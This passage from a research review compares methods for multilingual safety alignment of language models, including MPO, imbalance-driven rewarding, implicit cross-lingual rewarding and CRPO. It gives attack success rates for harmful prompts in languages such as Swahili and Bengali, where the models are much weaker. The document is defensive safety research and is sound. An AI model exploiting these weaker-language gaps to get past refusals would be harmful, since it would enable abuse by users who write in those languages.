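The constant of 1.58 came from the English gap. A developer who had never measured that gap would have to search for a good value, and the useful range is fairly narrow. A target of 0.5 leaves an attack success rate of 21%, and a target of 2.0 reduces general ability. Measuring the English gap on 100 pairs takes little compute and, in Llama, gives a good value without a search.

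It doesn't remove the need for tuning, though. The $\beta$ that Zhao and colleagues chose for Gemma gives it an average target of about 1.55, almost the same as Llama's 1.58. The match may be a coincidence, since there are only two models and three candidate values of $\beta$, but it makes a constant of about 1.5 worth trying on Gemma, as they tested constants only on Llama.

One constant may not suit every language either. In the Llama runs, a constant of 1.0 brought Arabic down to 1.90%, the same as MPO, while Swahili was still at 18.41% and kept improving up to a constant of 2.0. *CAPO* gives a reason to expect such differences. It argues that the same reward difference can represent preferences of different strength, and that similar pairs tend to show a larger difference in English than in Nepali because of how tokenizers split the text. A separate constant for each language would allow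 for this, but the languages share weights, so changing one target would probably affect the others.

#### Chinese as the target for Qwen

Qwen2.5 provides the best evidence that the source of the target matters as well as its size. Its average gaps are 1.87 in English and 1.81 in Chinese, so a rule based on size alone predicts almost identical results. The Chinese target did clearly better (all values are attack success rates in percent):

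| Language of the prompts | MultiJail, Chinese target | MultiJail, English target | AdvBench-X, Chinese target | AdvBench-X, English target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.30 | 9.52 | 1.92 | 2.12 |
| Chinese | 6.67 | 13.65 | 0.96 | 3.46 |
| Japanese | – | – | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Korean | 8.89 | 13.33 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Arabic | 13.02 | 13.97 | 3.65 | 5.00 |
| Bengali | 53.65 | 64.44 | 30.33 | 46.64 |
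| Swahili | 92.38 | 98.73 | 85.03 | 97.50 |
| Average | 30.32 | 35.61 | 18.24 | 22.98 |

The Chinese target does better in twelve of the thirteen comparisons and ties in the other. The results for languages within a run aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than twelve independent wins would be, but the 16-point difference in Bengali on AdvBench-X is large.

It is unclear why Chinese works better. Before training, Qwen was slightly safer in Chinese than in English on MultiJail but slightly less safe on AdvBench-X. Chinese gaps on individual examples might also be a better guide to the other languages, which would make the covariance term more useful. And if the retention term followed the choice of dominant language, the two runs protected different hidden states, so they differed in more than the target.

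Qwen's Chinese became less safe when English was the target, possibly because its Chinese gap started above its goal and the squared error pulled it down. This explanation is less convincing because the English gap also started above its goal when Chinese was the target, yet English became safer.

The Qwen result also weakens the argument that English makes a good target because its text has no translation errors. The Chinese pairs, which made the better target for Qwen, were presumably machine translations.

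### Harms that English misses

Another objection is that English may not be the right standard, even if the English target works on the tests. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western values. An English safety dataset is unlikely to include it, and a literal translation would lose the insult. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for South-East Asia, is designed to include topics that are sensitive in one country but may be harmless elsewhere.

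Zhao and colleagues reply that extending English behavior to other languages is reasonable because safety guidelines are universal principles, for which they cite the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They say they don't aim to impose particular cultural standards, and they leave aligning models with different cultures' values to future work.

The reply is right about much of what their tests measure, since instructions for robbing a bank are dangerous in any language. But even if a company applies one policy everywhere, its English training data may not cover every way of breaking it. MultiJail and AdvBench-X consist of translated English prompts, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model can handle harms that English speakers wouldn't think of.

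#### Missing prompts and wrong standards

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways in which English can fall short as a target. The benchmark covers ten countries, with one language for each, and two native speakers per country reviewed the test items.

One of its Korean prompts concerns *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit. The prompt asks how to forge a property record so that a home appears to have no earlier mortgage. Translating English prompts would never produce this request, so a dataset built that way would lack it. But once the request is written, a model would probably recognize the fraud in English too, so the English gap could still be a good target.

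Other items don't obviously call for a refusal. For example, many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away, and one scenario mentions a plan to do so as a minor detail of a larger task. The model should help with the task and point out the problem. A developer could write a preference pair with the warning in the preferred answer, but an English model may show little preference for that answer. Matching the English gap would then train the model to give the warning little weight.

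Ten leading models noticed 69.5% of such sensitivities in the American scenarios, 38.5% in the Turkish ones and 37.7% in the Indian ones. Disguised harmful requests succeeded 34.5% of the time for the United States and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Each country has its own prompts and its own language, so Choi and colleagues can't tell whether the prompts or the language cause the difference. They also found that models noticed more sensitivities when prompted in English rather than the local language if that language was non-European, and fewer if it was European. That favors English as a source of knowledge for some languages, even about local customs.

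Using local standards as the target also causes problems. The benchmark's legal category includes blasphemy laws and laws against insulting a monarch. A developer may want a model to warn a traveler about such laws but not to enforce them.

#### Does training on general harms carry over?

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts and label each one global or local. People everywhere would recognize a global harm, such as a question about how to commit suicide, while a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asks why the Badjao shouldn't receive an education. The harm is clearer to a reader who knows that the education system has excluded this Indigenous group.

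About a third of the prompts were local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. In English, 42% were local, so English has many local harms of its own and isn't a neutral standard.

The researchers then trained versions of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on different kinds of safety examples in six languages. They fine-tuned it on preferred answers and then applied DPO, with safety examples making up 15% of the data. The table shows the share of harmful answers in percent, with the untrained values calculated from the published reductions:

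| Safety examples used in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global harms alone cut harmful answers to local prompts by 59%, which supports the idea that a model can learn a general concept of harm. It did about as well on local prompts as training on both global and local harms. But training on local harms alone did better on both local and global prompts. The advantage of local training was much smaller with fine-tuning alone, where 10.9% of answers to local prompts were harmful after local training and 11.4% after global training.

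This is only indirect support for an English target. Native speakers wrote the original global prompts in their own languages, so these prompts don't carry English assumptions the way translations do. Averages can also hide specific failures. After training on both kinds of prompts, harmful answers in French fell overall but increased for local prompts.

Oppong and colleagues provide some evidence that language is a bigger obstacle than culture, at least in four African languages. They compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that native speakers had rewritten to fit local usage. In ten of twelve combinations of model and language, the rewritten prompts contained less of the English refusal direction, but the difference was never much more than three percentage points. The literal translations had already lost most of that direction. But the rewritten prompts kept the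 original harmful intent, so this comparison doesn't cover harms that exist only locally.

#### Judges that miss local harm

A model can also look safe because the judge misses the harm. Aakanksha and colleagues asked native speakers to check a sample of GPT-4's labels. For the model trained with fine-tuning and DPO, GPT-4 labeled 14.4% of the answers harmful, and the native speakers labeled 30.5% harmful. The two agreed on about 80% of the answers, which the paper describes as high agreement, but the human estimate was still about twice as high. The paper doesn't give separate figures for local and global prompts.

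*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, acknowledges that its GPT-4o judge may miss culturally specific harms. Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and had it translate each answer into English before labeling it. The translation could lose an insult like "banana", so their results would be a poor guide to local harm even if they had included local prompts.

#### Using local data

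Developers can train on local examples directly. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that preference data based on culturally informed feedback cut a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's harmful outputs from 71.96% to 3.07%. *Schützen* (2026) shows how to organize such material for testing, with one set of general-risk questions adapted to Bulgarian and German culture and a separate set written about each country's own sensitivities.

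For local data, a constant could be a better target than the English gap. If Filipino speakers added a pair about the Badjao to correct the model, and the model had only a small gap on the English version, MPO would set a low target for that pair. A constant of 1.58 would train the model to refuse the request as firmly as any other harmful one, and the pair wouldn't need an English translation. The developer would still have to trust the people who chose the examples, because a constant gives a mildly sensitive question the same target as a request for a weapon. Zhao and colleagues tested constants only on translated English pairs.

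## Rewards drawn from a model's stronger performance in English

Reward-gap matching takes one number per prompt from English, and the developer has to supply the safe and harmful answers used to compute it. A model can also generate the answers itself, using its stronger English. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, October 2024) introduced this approach. If a model writes better answers in English than in German, its English answer, translated into German, will usually be better than the answer it writes in German directly. The two German answers form a ranked pair without a human judge or a separate reward model.

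Yang and colleagues wanted models to be more helpful in their weaker languages, and they didn't test the method on harmful prompts. The safety evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who later compared the method with MPO.

### One prompt through one round

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread rise?", in English and in German (the answers and the numbers below are invented). A round of language-imbalance-driven rewarding then goes like this:

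1. The model answers both versions of the prompt. Its English answer explains what yeast does, and its German answer is one vague sentence.
2. The same model translates its English answer into German and its German answer into English.
3. For the German prompt, the translated English answer becomes the preferred answer and the original German one becomes the rejected answer. For the English prompt, the original English answer becomes the preferred one and the translated German answer the rejected one.
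4. The model trains on both pairs.

Write $y^e$ and $y^t$ for the answers that the model writes directly in English and in the target language, and $y^{e\to t}$ and $y^{t\to e}$ for their translations. With $\succ$ meaning "ranks above", the rules for the two prompts are

$$\text{for } x^t:\quad y^{e\to t} \succ y^t, \qquad\qquad \text{for } x^e:\quad y^e \succ y^{t\to e}.$$

The ranking depends only on the language an answer was originally written in, and nobody checks whether the English answer to a particular prompt is better.

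Training uses DPO plus a term for the likelihood of the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right].$$

DPO alone can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely. The second term, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), counteracts this by rewarding a higher probability for the preferred answer. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1.

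Suppose the preferred answer in the German pair has 80 tokens and a starting log-probability of −96. The model and its frozen copy are identical at first, so the DPO part of the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the likelihood part is 96/80 = 1.20. After a few updates, the preferred answer's log-probability has risen to −88 and the rejected answer's has fallen from −60 to −62. The gap $\Delta_\theta$ is now 8 + 2 = 10. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1.0, which lowers the DPO part to 0.31. The likelihood part is now 88/80 = 1.10, so the total loss has fallen from 1.89 to 1.41.

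In the main experiment, the researchers used Google Translate to translate 1,000 everyday English instructions into Spanish, French, German and Russian. Each instruction gives one pair in each of these languages and one in English, whose rejected answer is translated into English from one of the four languages, chosen at random. That makes 5,000 pairs, or a little over 300 updates per round.

In the next round, the improved model answers the same prompts, and a copy of it becomes the new reference model. DPO therefore limits drift only from the previous round's model, so a model could move far from the original over many rounds, though Yang and colleagues ran only two.

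### Whether translation preserves the ranking

The method fails if translation does so much damage that the English answer ends up worse than the native one. To check this, Yang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 100 instructions in seven languages and translate its own answers. GPT-4 scored the results from 0 to 10. GPT-4 also compared the two answers in 100 pairs per language, which gives the share of pairs in which the supposedly better answer won:

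| | English | Spanish | French | Italian | German | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, written directly | 9.60 | 8.34 | 6.43 | 6.66 | 4.69 | 2.21 | 0.76 |
| Score, translated | 8.03 | 9.32 | 9.17 | 8.72 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 7.89 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

(The translated answers in the English column come from the other languages. Those in the other columns come from English.)

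The English answers lose about half a point when translated into German, but on average they are still much better than answers written directly in German, which score only 4.69. The same order holds for English prompts, where the back-translations score about a point and a half below the originals.

Part of the difference is that Llama often replied in the wrong language, especially to Japanese and Russian prompts, and GPT-4 was instructed to penalize this. Training on the pairs in those languages may therefore teach the model which language to use as much as how to write a good answer. The size of the difference also depends on the judge. GPT-4o scored the same native answers 6.40 in German and 2.97 in Japanese, still far below the 9.68 in English.

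The translated answers did less well in direct comparisons than their average scores suggest. In Japanese they won 79% of the time, although a lead of more than seven points should win almost every time. In Spanish and Italian they won 57%, and with only 100 pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way, so they may have had no real advantage in those languages. (It is unclear how ties were counted, which could make 57% better than it looks.) Many of the training pairs are therefore probably in the wrong order. Training can still succeed if the correct pairs outweigh the wrong ones, but wrong pairs are a greater concern when they teach the model to prefer a harmful answer.

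### Gains in helpfulness

The researchers measured helpfulness by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions. The table shows the win rates in percent. The last row is a simpler method that trains the model to imitate its translated English answers, without using rejected answers.

| Llama-3-8B | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Average |
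|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.90 | 18.08 | 14.18 | 8.65 | 7.81 | 14.72 |
| After round one | 30.11 | 21.82 | 17.51 | 16.87 | 18.01 | 20.86 |
| After round two | 34.09 | 21.21 | 20.34 | 16.02 | 19.25 | 22.18 |
| Imitation only | 21.88 | 18.98 | 18.15 | 16.68 | 15.90 | 18.32 |

The win rate roughly doubled in German and more than doubled in Russian, which had the most room to improve. It rose even in Chinese, which was not in the training data. Qwen2-7B, a stronger multilingual model, also improved over two rounds, with its average win rate rising from 16.01% to 21.85%.

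Imitation accounts for much of the improvement in the weaker languages. Across the four languages other than English, the average was 12.2% before training, 17.4% after imitation and 19.2% after two rounds of the full method. In German, imitation did slightly better than two rounds of the full method. Imitation used a higher learning rate and three passes over the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected answers, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from having good German text to copy.

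The rejected answers seem to matter more in English. Imitation lowered the English win rate by three points, while the full method raised it by nine. The preferred English answers are the model's own, so they contain nothing it couldn't already write. The full method also contrasts them with worse answers, which gives the model something to move away from. Without the resulting improvement, a second round would have little purpose, because the English answers used to train the model in other languages would be no better than before.

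The second round still helped much less. The four weaker languages gained 6.4 points on average in round one and 0.7 in round two, and Spanish and German slipped back slightly. This is expected because the method relies on the difference between languages. As German catches up with English, the translated answer wins less often, and the pairs carry less information.

Languages in which the model is very weak gained the least. In a separate run judged by GPT-4o, two rounds raised Thai from 2.79% to 28.07%, but Bengali only from 1.05% to 4.49% and Swahili from 1.01% to 2.07%. Using Google Translate instead of the model's own translations raised the final figures to 5.99% for Bengali and 3.45% for Swahili. Poor translation is part of the problem, but Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of training can't make up for how little Bengali and Swahili the model saw earlier.

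### What the ranking means for a harmful prompt

For a question about bread, the English answer is usually better because the model knows more English. For a harmful request, the rule works only if the English answer is the safer one. There are four possible cases:

| English answer | Swahili answer | What the Swahili pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Complies | To refuse |
| Refuses | Refuses | To prefer one refusal to another |
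| Complies | Complies | To prefer one harmful answer to another |
| Complies | Refuses | To comply |

Llama-3.1's failure rates on the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF items suggest how often the useful case would occur. Llama failed to refuse 9 of the items in English and 57 in Swahili. If all nine English failures were also Swahili failures, 48 pairs would teach Llama to refuse; if none were, 57 would. Some of these pairs would contrast a refusal with an irrelevant answer instead of a harmful one. In Arabic, where Llama failed on only 15 items, between 6 and 15 pairs would be useful. Most of the Arabic pairs would contrast one refusal with another, so DPO would mostly lower the probability of refusals that were already fine.

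When the English answer complies with a harmful request, the likelihood term makes the problem worse by directly training the model to write the harmful text in Swahili. MPO also works less well when the model handles a prompt badly in English, but with MPO the developer at least knows which of the two answers is the refusal.

Filtering the prompts would remove most of these problems. In their math experiments, Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly in English, so they didn't have to assume that the English answer was better. The equivalent for safety would be to keep a prompt only if the model refuses it in English but not in the other language. That requires a judge who can recognize a refusal in Swahili. This makes the method less simple, but recognizing refusals is much easier than writing preference data.

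Even a perfectly filtered preference pair only ranks the refusal above the harmful answer; it doesn't set how large the gap between them should be. MPO uses the gap between the two in English as the target. A single well-chosen constant worked about as well for Llama, but the ranking doesn't provide that constant either.

The rejected Swahili answer in the ranking is one the model wrote when asked in Swahili, so training lowers the probability of a mistake the model made. This is an advantage over the pairs that Zhao and colleagues used for MPO, where the rejected answer is a translation of one from a dataset.

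### The safety tests on self-generated pairs

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether MPO depends on pairs from Google Translate, so they tried two ways of making pairs with a language model. One was language-imbalance-driven rewarding. The other was MAPO, a method for improving multilingual reasoning that She and colleagues published in 2024. (The similar names are a coincidence; MAPO has no reward-gap target.) For each source of data, the researchers compared the loss from the original method with MPO. The table shows Llama-3.1's attack success rates on MultiJail in percent, with DPO on the Google-translated pairs for comparison:

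| Pairs | Loss | Average | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 31.91 | 14.60 | 20.32 | 16.83 | 52.38 | 49.52 | 37.78 |
| Imbalance | DPO + likelihood | 34.45 | 1.90 | 6.03 | 19.37 | 18.10 | 80.00 | 81.27 |
| Imbalance | MPO | 5.61 | 2.22 | 2.86 | 6.67 | 1.90 | 8.89 | 11.12 |
| MAPO | DPO | 16.42 | 5.40 | 3.49 | 3.17 | 15.87 | 27.71 | 42.86 |
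| MAPO | MPO | 4.69 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 9.52 | 8.25 |
| Google Translate | DPO | 14.65 | 6.35 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 15.87 | 22.86 | 37.14 |

With the original loss, the imbalance pairs made Llama slightly less safe on average. It became much safer in English, Chinese and Korean, and in English it did even better than with MPO. But in Swahili, failures rose from 119 to 256 out of 315 prompts, and in Bengali from 156 to 252. A developer who tested only in the larger languages would have seen a small increase in failures in Arabic but otherwise thought that the training worked well.

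#### Did the test use the original method?

Zhao and colleagues write that the method uses the model's own translation ability to convert English preference data into the target languages. But the original method has no English preference data to convert. It creates a ranking by comparing a translated English answer with one that the model wrote directly in the target language.

The distinction changes what the model learns to avoid. In Zhao and colleagues' description, both Swahili answers are translations, one of a refusal and one of a harmful English answer. In the original procedure, the rejected answer is whatever Llama wrote in Swahili, which could be a harmful answer, a refusal or nonsense. The description is only one sentence long, and the test may have followed the original procedure more closely than it suggests. If the description is accurate, the 34.45% measures DPO and a likelihood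 term on self-translated safety data, not language-imbalance-driven rewarding. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many rounds they ran or how they chose the settings, so it is hard to know how well the original loss could have done.

If Llama was used to translate the harmful answers, it may have refused to translate some of them. Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety-trained models often do this when they built their benchmark. Any such refusal would be used as the rejected response, and training would make the model less likely to produce it. Zhao and colleagues don't mention checking for such refusals.

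#### Why Bengali and Swahili got worse

Bad translation is the most likely reason Bengali failures rose. Llama started out about as unsafe in Korean as in Bengali, but this training cut Korean failures by two thirds and raised Bengali ones by more than half. A flaw in the ranking should have affected both. The two languages differ in how well Llama writes them. Before this training, it scored 5.22 on MT-Bench in Korean and 3.98 in Bengali and Swahili. The likelihood term trains the model to reproduce its own translations token by token, so in Bengali it may have learned to write garbled refusals.

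Zhao and colleagues count gibberish as a successful attack, so their attack success rate may exaggerate the danger. Without separate counts of gibberish and harmful answers, nobody can tell whether the model became more willing to help with crimes or just less able to produce a recognizable refusal.

The likelihood term can't fully explain the damage. Plain fine-tuning on the Google-translated refusals, which is pure imitation, left Bengali at 31.75% and Swahili at 39.37%. MPO on the self-translated pairs, which involves no imitation, brought both close to 10%. So neither the term nor the translations had this effect separately, and the damage seems to come from combining them. Running plain DPO on the self-translated pairs and DPO with the likelihood term on the Google-translated ones would settle the question.

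MPO gives nearly the same result with all three sources of data, averaging 5.61%, 4.69% and 5.50%, the last on the Google-translated pairs. This is better evidence than the NLLB experiment that MPO can tolerate poor translations, because the imbalance pairs were evidently bad enough to ruin the results of another loss. But it is weak evidence that the English target is the reason, because Zhao and colleagues did not try a constant target or a SimPO loss on the same pairs, and either might have been just as stable.

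#### MAPO

MAPO samples several of a model's answers to a prompt in the target language. An external translation model then scores how consistent each answer is with the original model's answer in its dominant language. High-scoring answers are treated as preferred and low-scoring answers as rejected. Both answers in a pair are the original model's own text in the target language, and translation only affects the scores. That may be why DPO on MAPO pairs didn't suffer the collapse in Bengali and Swahili, although it still left Swahili slightly worse than before training.

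On harmful prompts, MAPO depends on English in the same way as imbalance rewarding does. If the English answer is a refusal, the Swahili answer closest to it is probably a refusal too, and the preference pair is good. If none of the sampled answers is a refusal, the pair contains two harmful answers, and training still teaches the model to prefer one over the other.

Zhao and colleagues also don't say how they ran MPO on this data. MPO needs the English reward gap for the same item, but MAPO's pairs have no English version of the two answers, so the researchers must have translated the pairs or used some other English pair for the target. The result still shows that MPO can use pairs in which the model wrote both answers, which is useful to a developer who has no harmful answers to translate.

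Yang and colleagues had already compared MAPO with their own imbalance method, but only on school math problems, so the results don't show which works better for safety. Llama-3-8B solved 51.5% of the problems in the five training languages before training. Two rounds of MAPO with the same amount of training data raised this to 61.3%. The imbalance method reached 61.8% after one round and 63.2% after two (averages calculated from the published scores). The choice between the two methods seems to matter little for math.

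### Scoring other languages with an English-tuned model

Both methods described so far produce a coarse signal. Language-imbalance-driven rewarding gives every English-derived answer the same rank, regardless of quality. In March 2025 the same group published a replacement that scores individual answers. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model already trained with DPO in English. The method compares that model's probabilities with those of its reference copy to get an implicit reward, then uses this reward to judge answers in other languages.

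For each prompt in a target language, the model writes ten answers. The score of an answer $y^t$ is

$$R(y^t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^t \mid p_t, x^e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t \mid p_t, x^e)} - \lambda\,|y^t|.$$

The prompt in the formula is in English and consists of the original instruction $x^e$ and a short prefix $p_t$ that tells the model to answer in the target language. So a German answer gets its score as if the user had asked in English for a reply in German. The reward should be most reliable with English prompts because DPO used them to teach the model its preferences. The last term subtracts a small amount $\lambda$ for each token, because scores of this kind tend to favor long answers.

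The highest- and lowest-scoring of the ten answers form a preference pair for the original German prompt. Training again uses DPO plus the likelihood term, for two rounds.

The DPO-style reward gap was a poor guide to safety across languages, but this method may still work because it only uses the score to rank ten answers to one prompt, all in the same language. Yang and colleagues also avoided the problem of the missing reference model by choosing a version of Llama-3-8B whose checkpoints from before and after DPO are both public.

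#### How accurate the scores are

The researchers tested several ways of scoring by asking GPT-4o to compare the two answers in 100 pairs per language. These are the shares in which GPT-4o agreed with the ranking:

| Method of scoring | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, answer in its own language | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
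| Prompt and answer in the target language | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Answer translated into English | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Separate reward model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Using an English prompt clearly helps, which gives some independent support for treating a model's preferences as most reliable in English. Translating the answers into English before scoring them did no better than guessing. The group found in 2024 that translation preserves the ranking, but that task was easier because the translated answer only had to keep ranking above a native answer that was often much worse. Here, translation has to preserve smaller differences between ten answers from the same model in the same language, and it apparently doesn't.

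The new scores have an average accuracy of about 0.65 in the four languages other than English, the same as the imbalance pairs in the earlier paper. This comparison is rough because the models and judges were different, but it suggests that any advantage of the new method may come less from better labels than from the pairs themselves, which contain no translated text and consist of the best and worst of ten answers.

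#### Results

This table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in percent. The last column adjusts the average for length, since the judge tends to favor longer answers:

| Llama-3-8B, tuned on English | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before multilingual training | 17.35 | 12.41 | 13.09 | 11.87 | 13.82 | 13.71 | 12.27 |
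| Imbalance rewarding, better of two rounds | 20.97 | 16.69 | 15.54 | 15.22 | 16.60 | 17.00 | 13.91 |
| Implicit rewarding, round one | 26.40 | 19.49 | 21.20 | 19.69 | 22.50 | 21.86 | 16.52 |
| Implicit rewarding, round two | 31.38 | 23.37 | 25.35 | 26.27 | 25.76 | 26.43 | 18.24 |

The new method gained about 13 points in two rounds, compared with about 3 for the older one. Adjusting for length removes more than half of the new method's gain, because the model's answers grew by about a third despite the length penalty. The same adjustment removes half of the older method's gain, which casts some doubt on the 2024 results too, since they were not adjusted for length. In this setup, the second round of imbalance rewarding also lowered performance in most languages, so the shrinking gains in the earlier paper may have been close to their limit.

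The implicit rewards also did better in low-resource languages, though Swahili again lagged. Over two rounds, the win rate without length adjustment rose from 4.35% to 14.09% in Bengali and from 3.43% to 6.28% in Swahili.

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues measure helpfulness and general knowledge but do not test harmful prompts. Using the method for safety would require an English model whose preference training had taught it to refuse, so that refusals earned a high implicit reward. At least one of the ten answers would also have to be a refusal. This is likely for Llama in most languages but not for Qwen2.5 in Swahili, where it refused only 6 of 315 MultiJail prompts. If none of the ten answers were a refusal, the method would pick the highest-scoring harmful answer and train the model to write it.

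The length penalty could also cause trouble on harmful prompts. The researchers chose $\lambda$ to make the preferred and rejected answers about equally long, which is sensible for ordinary questions. But a correct ranking of answers to harmful prompts puts short refusals above long harmful answers, so equalizing the lengths would mean penalizing refusals for being short. A developer would do better to set $\lambda$ on harmless prompts and keep it fixed.

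### Ranking answers across languages

In August 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, proposed Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO), which puts English and target-language answers into a single ranking. It starts from ordinary English preference data and a translation of it, so the judgment of which answer is better comes from the dataset and not from the model's stronger English. Each target-language prompt then has four possible answers, which CRPO ranks as follows:

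$$y_w^t \succ y_w^e \succ y_l^t \succ y_l^e.$$

Each answer has a relevance label $\psi$, a number that is higher the earlier the answer comes in this order.

The good answer in the target language ranks first, followed by the good English answer, the bad answer in the target language and the bad English answer. The model should therefore put quality before language, but choose the answer in the user's language when two are equally good.

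Four answers make six pairs, and CRPO applies a DPO-style loss to all of them at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} w_{ij}\,\log\!\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)\right], \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x^t)}.$$

If there were only one pair and its weight were 1, this would be exactly the DPO loss. The weights come from research on search engines, where a mistake near the top of the results matters more than one near the bottom:

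$$w_{ij} = \left|G_i - G_j\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+d)} - \frac{1}{\log(2+d)}\right|.$$

Here $G_i$ is a gain that grows with the answer's label, typically $2^{\psi_i} - 1$, and $d$ is the number of places between the two answers in the model's current ranking. The full loss is $(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$. The likelihood term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ applies only to the good answer in the target language.

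Lee and colleagues trained three models on 3,000 sampled preference pairs and their translations by a GPT-5 chat model, holding back a tenth for testing. They compared CRPO with DPO on the same English and translated pairs, and with CLO, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers in the target language to English ones. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate, in percent, of each version of Llama-3-8B against a version trained only to imitate example answers. A value of 50 means no improvement.

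| Llama-3-8B | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.24 | 59.24 | 64.97 | 46.23 | 34.77 |
| CLO | 58.70 | 52.42 | 53.94 | 43.78 | 35.67 |
| CRPO | 62.45 | 67.97 | 68.45 | 61.84 | 53.86 |

CRPO's lead over DPO is small in Chinese and large in Swahili and Bengali, where DPO left the model worse than imitation had. CRPO had the highest adjusted win rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language, but it doesn't fix weak language ability. The CRPO version of Llama-2-7B, an older model, won only 44.07% of its comparisons in Swahili and 37.52% in Bengali.

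Lee and colleagues describe tests of conversation, general knowledge and reading comprehension, but not safety. Much of the ranking would make sense for harmful prompts if refusals were treated as the good answers. In particular, it places an English refusal above a harmful answer in Swahili, a comparison that neither DPO nor MPO makes. The user may not be able to read the refusal, but that is better than receiving harmful instructions.

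Two other comparisons in the ranking would not make the model safer. The order of the two refusals concerns only language. The order of the two harmful answers trains the model to prefer complying in Swahili to complying in English, which developers would not want. With illustrative labels of 3, 2, 1 and 0, these two pairs receive about 43% of the total weight once the model has the order right. Developers could easily drop the pair of harmful answers, and the ranking would no longer train the model to prefer one over the other.

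## Results in languages left out of training, and independent comparisons

No developer can write preference pairs for every language, so it matters whether safety training carries over to languages it didn't cover. The MPO paper has no direct test of this, because Zhao and colleagues trained on every individual language in their main tables. Their mixed-language test, CSRT, provides only indirect evidence, since a model may recognize a mixed request from the words in languages it was trained on.

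Language-imbalance-driven rewarding has one held-out result, from Yang, Wu and colleagues, who left Chinese out of training. In the first round, the model's Chinese responses gained 32.2 points, measured as the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. The comparisons measured helpfulness, not safety.

Two studies from 2026 are more useful because each reran MPO and tested it on harmful prompts in languages left out of training. In both, MPO made responses safer in most of these languages but did not consistently outperform ordinary preference training. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so they had more reason to get good results from those than from MPO.

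### Training on four languages and testing on six others

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained four models on harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in six other languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese). Their method, multilingual self-distillation (MSD), gives a model the English version of a prompt and an instruction to reason in English, then trains the same model to produce similar next-token probabilities without that help. It needs translated prompts but no written answers.

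The table shows percentage attack success rates on MultiJail for held-out languages only. The averages are calculated from the published scores. The MSD column is for the version that trains on answers the model writes without help.

| Model | Held-out languages | Untrained | DPO | MPO | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 99.05 | 97.46 | 56.51 | 33.33 |
| | Average of the other five | 9.53 | 3.81 | 11.87 | 2.47 |
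| Qwen3-8B | Swahili | 94.92 | 94.92 | 72.38 | 67.62 |
| | Average of the other five | 13.40 | 12.25 | 6.48 | 4.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | Swahili | 32.06 | 24.44 | 26.67 | 3.17 |
| | Average of the other five | 18.98 | 17.59 | 17.39 | 2.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | Swahili | 69.52 | 53.33 | 14.92 | 4.13 |
| | Average of the other five | 20.76 | 3.62 | 11.49 | 2.22 |

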